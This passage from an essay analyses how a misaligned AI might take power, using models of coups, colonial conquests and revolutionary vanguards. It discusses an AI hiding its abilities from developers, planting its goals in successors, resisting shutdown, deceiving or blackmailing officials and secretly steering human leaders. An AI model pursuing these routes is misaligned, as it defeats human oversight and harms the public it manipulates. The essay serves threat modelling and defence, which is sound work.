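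Orbach uses these cases to argue that Singh underrates ideology, and adds that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. Even in Ghana, control of the message did not always decide the outcome. Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that plotters in 1967 succeeded in confusing their opponents, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized television channels, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

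In three of these cases, a coup failed after a leader whom people recognised appeared, alive and opposed to it. An AI that could imitate a leader's face and voice would make such appearances less convincing, even when they were real. Defenders could prepare by giving commanders a way to check who had issued an order without relying on a familiar face or voice.

Governments also try to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means maintaining rival forces, such as a presidential guard outside the army's command. This makes coordination harder because plotters must win over or neutralise a force whose officers they may hardly know. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied counterbalancing in the Middle East and North Africa and found it effective, but which strategies worked best depended on whether elite officers or their juniors were plotting. The evidence comes from one region, and we cannot tell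 from it whether rival AI systems would restrain one another as rival regiments do.

### Which parts of a coup need a human

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes three ways in which advanced AI could help people seize a state. Each applies differently to an AI acting for itself.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. In one of the essay's scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the army deploys them in a hurry because a foreign rival is doing the same. This requires a human with authority, since an AI cannot order an army to replace its soldiers. But an AI could still benefit from the order, because if the robots had goals of their own, the leader would already have dismissed the people who could have stopped them.

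AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive might tell AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until some of the loyal systems controlled weapons. A misaligned AI that helped to build its successors could try to pass on its own goals in the same way, without a human plotter. It would need its developers' trust instead of an executive's rank. It would also need to know how to give a successor particular goals, which its own developers had failed to do with it.

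The third danger is that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a coup or break into computers. An executive can order that colleagues be denied access, but an AI can't do this to its developers, although it might hide some of its abilities from them. An AI with enough skill could, however, break into military robots without anyone's consent. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

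That observation complicates their recommendation that governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each of five suppliers has an independent 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. If a coup needs three of the five forces, the chance that at least three are disloyal is below 1%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. But if any one force could win while the others stood by, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 41%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal forces would resist. It also helps much less if all five suppliers built their systems with the same flawed model.

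A human coup would lead most directly to AI rule if the plotters relied on a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that plotters could do so unknowingly if the AI hid its aims. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from them. Estrella Ureña was in a similar position in 1930, when he led a successful revolt but depended on an army that answered to Trujillo. The plotters would supply the authority that the AI lacked, while believing they were using that authority for themselves.

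### Outsiders who found local allies

Conquerors from abroad are closer to an AI without a trusted position, because they held no office in the countries they took. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three such cases that a small group can quickly conquer large parts of the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés first fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from goods such as salt and cotton. By the final siege in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

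Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a war between two brothers for the throne was ending. He invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, killed his attendants and took him hostage. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, including the Huancas and the Cañari, then supplied the Spaniards with warriors, porters and food.

The English East India Company was a trading company with forts and soldiers on the Indian coast. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured its settlement at Calcutta. Bankers and commanders at his court already wanted to replace him with Mir Jafar, one of his generals, and the Company joined their plot. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. Most of that army stood by because its commanders had agreed not to fight.

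None of these challengers had to pay its allies what the two-group model suggests. Mir Jafar even promised to pay the Company and its officers for their help. The model required a large payment because it assumed that the helper lived in a democracy and would be worse off after the change. Suppose instead that a ruler already taxes the helper at 50%, which leaves it with a welfare of 1/8 a period, and that the helper expects the challenger to tax it at 18%, which would raise its welfare to 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.6, an even chance of that improvement is worth about 0.16 to the helper. If it would lose one period's welfare when the challenge failed, an even chance of failure would reduce its expected welfare by only about 0.06. The helper would therefore help without being paid, and might even pay the challenger.

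An AI would therefore win allies most easily among people whom existing institutions treat badly, or who think they are losing to a rival. It could offer them help in winning a contest they already wanted to win, as Clive did with Mir Jafar. Shulman imagines a similar bargain with countries that lag behind.

### What disease explains, and what the allies received

Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico and Peru, while most Spaniards had acquired immunity in childhood. Restall (2003), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons.

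The order of events helps to separate these causes. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. Smallpox then killed the new Aztec emperor and weakened Tenochtitlan's defence before the siege. Disease therefore helps to explain why the city fell, but not why Cortés found allies. In Peru, an epidemic came before the Spanish conquest and probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, which led to the war between the brothers. Disease may therefore have created the division that Pizarro used. In Bengal, disease gave the Company no such advantage, since Europeans died there in large numbers.

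The allies' rewards varied with how long the conquerors needed them. This fits Myerson's account of which promises a winner keeps. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and avoided the grants that put many other native communities under individual Spaniards. But they had to petition the crown for decades to defend their privileges, and Spain ruled the whole region, in violation of treaties it had signed. The Spaniards still wanted Tlaxcalan soldiers and settlers for other frontiers, and in 1591 hundreds of families moved north in return for new privileges.

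The Huancas' leaders gave Spanish courts detailed records of the men and goods they had supplied. They won honours, but their people still had to pay tribute. Pizarro's men made a young prince, Manco Inca, emperor in name and treated him so badly that he rebelled. Mir Jafar became ruler of Bengal, but his treasury could not cover what he had promised. The Company replaced him three years later.

### Are the conquests precedents for an AI takeover?

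Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers and faced wealthier enemies, some with more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that all three men won with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the places they attacked, and only a modest lead in technology and cunning. The invaders also fought among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that was sent to arrest him.

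If modest advantages were enough for past conquerors, an AI might not need godlike technology to take over. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that could begin by advising one human faction against another and become the real ruler while people who obeyed it put down those who did not. Kokotajlo does not discuss the East India Company's rise in Bengal, but it resembles this scenario more closely than the Spanish conquests do, because the Company governed for years behind rulers it had installed.

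Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might need chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's success is the best evidence for withdrawing it, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he set out to hold ports, and holding a port from the sea is easier than governing an empire. The caveat seems right for Peru but less clearly right for Mexico, where Cortés had gathered allies before the epidemic began.

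The claim that the technological lead was modest is also doubtful for the Americas. The Spaniards had horses, steel swords and armour, and experience of fighting in close formation, none of which their opponents had met before. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection and argues that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico. That is plausible, but the reason could be that the warriors would have belonged to a local faction. Cortés had no history with any faction, and he claimed to represent a powerful king overseas. Kokotajlo grants that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés an audience.

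An AI would lack some of these advantages. The Aztecs' neighbours hated Tenochtitlan and had no settled view of Spaniards, whereas many people already distrust AI. Cortés's allies could also see that he was a man with a few hundred soldiers to feed, and they may have expected to control him later. An AI might benefit if people made the same mistake about it, because in the two-group model people demand less in return for helping a challenger they think they could remove.

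Kokotajlo also asks why local rulers did not divide the quarrelling Spaniards and defeat them one by one, and answers in part that the Spaniards were presumably united "in the ways that mattered". This explains little, since it infers their unity from their success. It is an open question whether rival AI systems would unite against people as the rival Spaniards did, or whether some would accept a better offer from defenders.

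### When a challenger becomes an incumbent

The ruler models begin to apply when a challenger can command force and collect revenue without anyone's permission. The five challengers gained these two abilities at different times.

| Challenger | Command of the decisive force | Regular revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Trujillo | 1928, as head of the future army's only force | 1930, as president |
| Mobutu | 1960, as army chief of staff, though rival forces remained | 1965, after his second takeover |
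| Cortés | 1519, through a captive emperor; lost in 1520 and regained in 1521 | After 1521, from tribute |
| Pizarro | 1532, through a captive emperor | A ransom in 1533, then tribute |
| East India Company | 1757, after Plassey | Three districts in 1760, and all of Bengal in 1765 |

All five gained some command before they had regular revenue, and they were vulnerable until they had it. Cortés governed Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor, Moctezuma, for about half a year. His power depended on the city obeying Moctezuma, and when the city rebelled in 1520, the Spaniards had to fight their way out with heavy losses. Manco Inca's revolt in 1536 destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he failed to retake his capital.

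The Company gained the ruler's advantages one at a time. Before Plassey, it needed the plotters at court to act. Afterwards, Mir Jafar depended on its troops, so it stayed in place unless someone could drive it out. In 1760 it gave the throne to his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenue of three districts. It could now replace a ruler who displeased it by making an offer to his rival, much as the dictator in the ruler model answers a revolt. Mir Qasim later turned against it and found powerful allies, but the Company defeated them in 1764. A year later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which let it pay its army with taxes from the people the army controlled.

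For an AI, command would mean being able to prevent others from shutting it down, and revenue would mean being able to obtain computers, electricity and labour without anyone's approval. It might gain both abilities gradually, without a seizure. The East India Company still presented itself as the emperor's tax collector long after it controlled Bengal, so defenders would do better to watch for these two abilities than for a declaration of hostility.

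Controlling a captive ruler is a weak form of command. An AI that controlled a minister through deception or blackmail would be in a position like that of Cortés in early 1520, when he ruled through the captive Moctezuma, and it might lose that control when the minister's subordinates stopped complying. Defenders could shorten the time that subordinates keep complying by deciding in advance who takes over when a leader appears to be acting under pressure.

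### The attempts that history leaves out

Records of coups leave out many failures, as histories of rebellion do. In the Cline Center's data, 54% of the coups that plotters launched succeeded. Counting the 281 recorded conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%. Many other plotters must have given up before anyone noticed. If there were 1,000 such plots, counting them too would lower the rate to about 22%. But governments may have invented some of the recorded conspiracies as an excuse to arrest their critics, and counting those would make the success rate look too low.

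Conquests are harder to count than coups because nobody keeps a comparable list. Kokotajlo denies having picked only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier been sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and had to beg the emperor's pardon four years later.

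Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can sometimes win needs only a few successes, so these failures do not refute it. But they count against using the conquests to estimate how often an attempt would work. The Company could try again because the emperor accepted a fine and let it resume trading. Whether an AI gets a second attempt would depend partly on whether its developers recognised the first as an attempt, or corrected it as an ordinary fault and put the system back to work.

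## Ask whether an AI could lead a mass movement

A revolution needs many ordinary people, rather than the few army commanders whom coup plotters and conquerors looked for. Political scientists use "vanguard" to mean a small organised group that acts first to bring a larger population into revolt. Lenin imagined it as made up of professional revolutionaries. A vanguard may pay its first recruits to overcome their fear of acting alone. It could hardly pay a whole population, but it can change what people believe about the government and about one another.

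Models of vanguards already begin with a challenger, but we still need to check whether their results hold when the leader is an AI that wants something its followers would reject.

### What an attack shows about public anger

People who hate their government often don't know how many others hate it too. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to persuade them that discontent is widespread. The results of its campaign depend on its effort and on luck. They also depend on how much the public dislikes the government, because guerrillas need neighbours who will hide them and keep quiet.

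Suppose people expect ten attacks in a year, six from the group's own efforts and four from the usual amount of public help. If the group manages fourteen, people attribute some of the extra attacks to luck and the rest to public anger. Each person then expects more people to join a revolt and is readier to join, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed. If many people were nearly ready to join, a small increase in violence can set off a large uprising.

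Extra effort doesn't make a revolution more likely if everyone expects it. If people know that the group has trained harder and expect 14 attacks, they learn nothing from seeing 14. The group must make the effort anyway, because 10 attacks would now look like a loss of support. Bueno de Mesquita finds that the chance of revolution would be the same if the group could commit to doing as little as possible. This changes if the attacks also weaken the government, since that damage doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

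An AI might not need help from neighbours to carry out attacks. If it could cause a blackout on its own, the blackout would be evidence of its skill but not of public anger. Online support would be poor evidence too, because an AI could invent thousands of supporters. But people would know to discount this evidence only if they knew an AI was responsible. Suppose a hidden AI carries out four attacks and guerrillas carry out ten, but people credit all 14 to the guerrillas. They allow only for the effort they expect from the guerrillas, so they mistake much of the AI's work for a sign of public anger. Until somebody traced the attacks, a hidden AI could therefore mislead people in a way that a well-known vanguard could not. Once people knew that such deception was common, they would also take less notice of real protests.

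### Why vanguards look more effective than they are

The same model always has an equilibrium in which nobody joins. Where people expect nobody to join, a vanguard has no reason to make an effort, so active vanguards appear only in societies already close to revolt.

In 20 of 100 hypothetical countries, people would revolt if the signs were good, and in the other 80 nobody ever expects anyone else to act. Vanguards become active only in the 20, and ten of those have revolutions. A historian would find revolutions in half the countries with active vanguards and in none of the others, even if those ten would have had revolutions without a vanguard.

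Lenin's success in 1917 is poor evidence that a small group, whether of humans or AIs, could start a revolution wherever it liked. Russians had already risen in 1905, and by 1917 the First World War had weakened the state that had defeated them.

Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning leaders to groups at random. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) studied trade unions in Myanmar. They randomly placed union leaders in workers' discussions of a coming minimum-wage negotiation, and the leaders built agreement around the union's preferred policy. In a separate experiment on collective action, leaders also increased participation by helping people coordinate. This is good evidence that leaders can change what a group does. But these leaders came from the workers' own movement, and discussing wages is much safer than joining a revolt.

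### The leader who always calls for revolt

A call to revolt can also persuade people that change would be good for them. In the main model of *Vanguards in Revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2019), a vanguard decides whether to revolt, and a citizen sees that decision before choosing whether to join. The revolt succeeds only if both take part, and the government punishes a vanguard that acts alone. Neither the vanguard nor the citizen knows whether life would be better after the revolt, but each has some private evidence, so the citizen can learn from the vanguard's decision.

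Suppose change would be either good for the citizen, worth 1, or bad, worth −1, with equal odds. The leader's evidence is right 80% of the time, and joining the revolt lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.3. If the leader calls for revolt only when the evidence favors change, a call means an 80% chance that change would be good. The citizen's expected gain from change rises from 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.3, so he joins. If the leader calls for revolt whatever the evidence, the citizen learns nothing from the call. His expected gain stays at 0, so he stays home.

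A leader can be somewhat too eager to act and still keep followers. In this example, the citizen still follows a leader who always acts when the news is good and acts up to a third of the time when it is bad.

In the full model, the citizen also has evidence of his own. Suppose it is right two thirds of the time. He then follows the selective leader even when his own evidence is bad, but he needs good evidence of his own to follow the leader who always moves. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove the general result that a more radical vanguard acts more often and citizens follow it less. In their numerical examples, the chance of a successful revolution first rises as the vanguard becomes more radical, then falls. A government may therefore prefer an extreme opponent to a moderate one. Shadmehr and Bernhardt suggest that this could explain newspaper reports that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria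 was funding al-Qaeda while fighting it.

An AI known to have alien goals would resemble the leader who always moves. It would want change whether or not change was good for people, so they could learn nothing from its call for revolt. Even if its evidence were right 99% of the time, the expected gain from following it would still be 0 as long as it called for revolt whatever the evidence showed. If it openly joined an existing cause, it might even put off people who would otherwise have supported that cause.

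A human vanguard can make up for a lack of trust by punishing people who stay at home. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that more radical vanguards want to use more coercion, but not so much that people completely ignore their own evidence. An AI could coerce people this way only if it could find and harm those who refused.

### When people might follow it anyway

Desperate people are less choosy about leaders. Suppose life under the present government is worth −0.5 to the citizen instead of 0. He then follows even the leader who always moves, because that gives him −0.3 on average after subtracting what he loses by joining. He would still prefer the selective leader, with whom he averages −0.1. But if life under the government were worth less than −0.9, he would want a revolt even after bad news, and would prefer the leader who always moves.

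Shadmehr and Bernhardt find a similar sudden switch in their model and use it to interpret the Iranian Revolution. Support moved quickly from cautious opponents of the Shah to Ayatollah Khomeini as conditions worsened in the late 1970s. An AI with alien goals would find it harder to win followers if people were certain that it would bring the bad outcome, because they would then follow it only if the present were worth less than −1.3.

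Fear could bring in other followers. Majumdar and Mukand argue in *The Leader as Catalyst* (2010) that people sometimes join a leader they know to be self-serving because they hope membership will protect them from the changes he makes. They give the Nazi Party in Germany and the Baath Party in Iraq as examples. Suppose a harmful change has a 40% chance of happening whether or not any one person joins, and would harm outsiders by 1 unit and members by only 0.2. Joining then reduces a person's expected harm by 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 they lose by joining.

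This reasoning requires people to believe that the AI could win and would treat its followers better than everyone else. Like Myerson's captains, they would have reason to doubt the second point if the AI would not need them after winning.

### Rewards that cost the leader nothing

The pride that motivates ideological rebels uses up none of a leader's resources, however many people join. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood called the satisfaction people get from helping to make history "pleasure in agency." Morris and Shadmehr (2023), in *Inspiring Regime Change*, ask how a leader should tie this reward to different levels of participation. People enjoy it only if the movement wins, and there is a limit to how much of it even a charismatic leader can inspire.

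Suppose that the greatest pride anyone can feel is worth one unit of effort. Someone who gives the movement a 60% chance of winning will then do up to 0.6 units of work for it. The leader cannot see how optimistic each person is. The model implies that when the government is only just weak enough to fall, people's estimates of the movement's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The results below assume that the leader offers full pride for a fixed amount of effort and none for less.

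| Effort the leader asks for | Share of people who take part | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 |

The movement wins if total effort at least equals the government's strength, so the leader should ask for an effort of 0.5. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, the leader does better by offering some pride for smaller contributions. For example, if the cost is the square of the effort, the more optimistic half of the population each put in about 0.61, and someone who gives the movement a one-in-four chance of winning puts in a quarter as much. Morris and Shadmehr call the group that puts in the most effort the "vanguard". It forms without anyone appointing it, because optimistic people are easier to motivate.

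They also find that greater differences among potential rebels, such as inequality, make a revolution less likely. Division therefore helps whoever is already in power, as in the ruler models.

An AI could benefit from this kind of reward because followers would not have to trust it to pay them. An AI that talked to each person privately might also be able to judge how optimistic they were and ask them to do as much as they were willing to. In the example with equal costs, this would double the total effort to 0.5, and the movement could bring down a government twice as strong.

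Followers might object if they talked to each other and found that the AI had asked much more of some than of others. A greater difficulty is that people are proud of carrying out their own intentions, and someone who learned that an AI had planned the movement for its own purposes might feel used. If that halved the pride people expected to feel, it would also halve the total effort.

### How leaders prove that they are sincere

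Human leaders can earn trust by suffering for their cause. *Revolutionary leaders and the punishment of critics* (Sander 2024) models citizens who don't know whether a leader wants to change the political system or only to rule. They take risks for the movement only if they are confident enough that he wants change.

Suppose that holding office is worth 10 to either kind of leader, and that changing the system is worth another 4 to the sincere one. If the government's punishment for speaking out is a loss of 8, both will speak out for the chance of power, so doing so doesn't show which kind a leader is. If the loss is 12, only the sincere leader speaks out, and people can trust him. At 15, neither does. A government that raises the punishment from 8 to 12 may therefore create the trusted opponent it was trying to prevent, unless it also frightens his followers into staying at home.

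Sander's examples include Nelson Mandela, who spent 27 years in prison and later became president of South Africa, and Alexei Navalny, who returned to Russia in 2021 although he expected the authorities to arrest him. Navalny died in prison three years later and Vladimir Putin stayed in power, so proof of sincerity is not always enough to unseat a ruler.

It is unclear how much any punishment would harm an AI. Deleting one copy might do it almost no harm if others survived. Retraining could harm it more by changing its goals, but the public could not easily check whether that had happened. If an AI expected to gain enormously from power, people might have no punishment severe enough to test it.

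Even a severe punishment would answer only part of the question. Sander's test separates leaders who want the privileges of office from leaders who want to change the system. A misaligned AI might pass because it strongly wants change, even if that change would be terrible for its followers. This can happen with human leaders too. Sander cites research by Kim, which found that ideologically motivated revolutionaries who gain power are more likely than other leaders to commit mass killings.

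Leaders also use radical demands to gain trust. *Radicalism in Mass Movements* (Chen and Suen, 2019) shows that such demands can convince people that the situation is serious, though they are not evidence of good character. In the paper's model, only the leader knows how bad conditions are. Suppose he can propose a reform of size 4, 6 or 8. His ideal is 6 if conditions are mild and 9 if they are severe, and he values success less the further the reform is from his ideal.

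| Proposal | Chance of success | Expected gain if conditions are mild | Expected gain if conditions are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, if citizens think conditions are mild | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6, if citizens think conditions are severe | 70% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 8, if citizens think conditions are severe | 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In severe conditions the leader would like to propose 6. But people don't take a proposal of 6 as a sign of crisis, because if they did, he would gain by making it in mild conditions too. They believe a proposal of 8, because he would gain nothing by making it in mild conditions. To be believed, he has to accept a 50% chance of success instead of 70%. Chen and Suen use the model to interpret radical movements such as Hong Kong's Occupy Central, which blocked major roads for 77 days in 2014 and won no political concessions.

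Citizens can make this inference only if they know roughly what the leader wants. If an AI wanted the most extreme change in every situation, an extreme proposal would be no sacrifice, so citizens would learn nothing about conditions from it. If citizens had no idea what the AI wanted, they could not tell whether a proposal was a sacrifice.

Sander's argument does not apply to democracies, where people can replace a government by voting and usually regard violence against it as illegitimate. An AI that wanted a mass following there would probably do better to support a party than to start a revolt. Voting takes little effort and carries almost no risk, so supporters might need less proof of sincerity.

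### Working through human leaders and existing causes

An AI that nobody would follow could still advise someone people would follow. A human leader can go to prison for his beliefs, has a record of when he called for action and when he held back, and can make his followers proud. The AI could also wait for a suitable leader to appear. Shadmehr and Bernhardt find that people are more willing to follow a leader who emerges from the crowd than an established vanguard, because such a leader could have left the risk to somebody else and so acts only on more favorable information.

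This plan requires the AI to hide its part in the movement from the followers. In the example of the selective leader, a call to revolt was worth 0.6 to the citizen. Suppose he suspects that the leader is a front for an AI that always calls for revolt and whose victory would certainly be bad for him. He still joins as long as he thinks the chance of this is below about 19%. If joining took no effort and carried no risk, as is almost true of voting, he would tolerate a chance of up to 38%. The AI therefore doesn't need perfect secrecy, and it could succeed despite more suspicion in an election than in a revolt.

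The AI would also have to deceive the leader or rely on his silence. A leader who knew what the AI was doing could confess, or demand a growing share of control. A deceived leader would take the AI's advice only while it suited his own aims. AI systems can change people's opinions in short conversations, but guiding a politician for years without his noticing would be much harder.

The AI would usually have to maintain the concealment after victory, since the human leader would be the one taking office. He would command the army and could order his engineers to shut the AI down. The AI would need him to remain deceived or dependent until it could protect itself.

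Yevno Azef is a partial precedent from Russian history. He led the fighting organisation of the Socialist Revolutionary Party from 1903 to 1908 while the tsar's police paid him as an informer. The comrades who risked their lives beside him did not know. But the police did not control him, and he helped organise the murder of the interior minister, who was in charge of the police. Azef's career suggests that a leader can hide a secret sponsor for years, and that the leader may still act against the sponsor's interests.

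An AI would have less to hide if it supported a cause that already suited it, such as a campaign to let AI systems own property or to block a law that would make them easier to switch off. Sincere supporters might welcome its help, knowing it came from an AI. The AI would then need to hide only what it meant to do after the campaign succeeded. Defenders who looked only for secret involvement would miss an AI that helped openly.

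Governments would have a reason to accuse any troublesome movement of being an AI front. Suppose 5% of movements were fronts, investigators classified movements correctly 90% of the time, and the government accused only those they identified as fronts. An accusation would then raise the chance that a movement was a front to about 32%, enough to stop the citizen in the example from joining. If the government accused every movement, the chance would remain 5%, and people would have no more reason to heed the accusation than to heed a leader who always calls for revolt.
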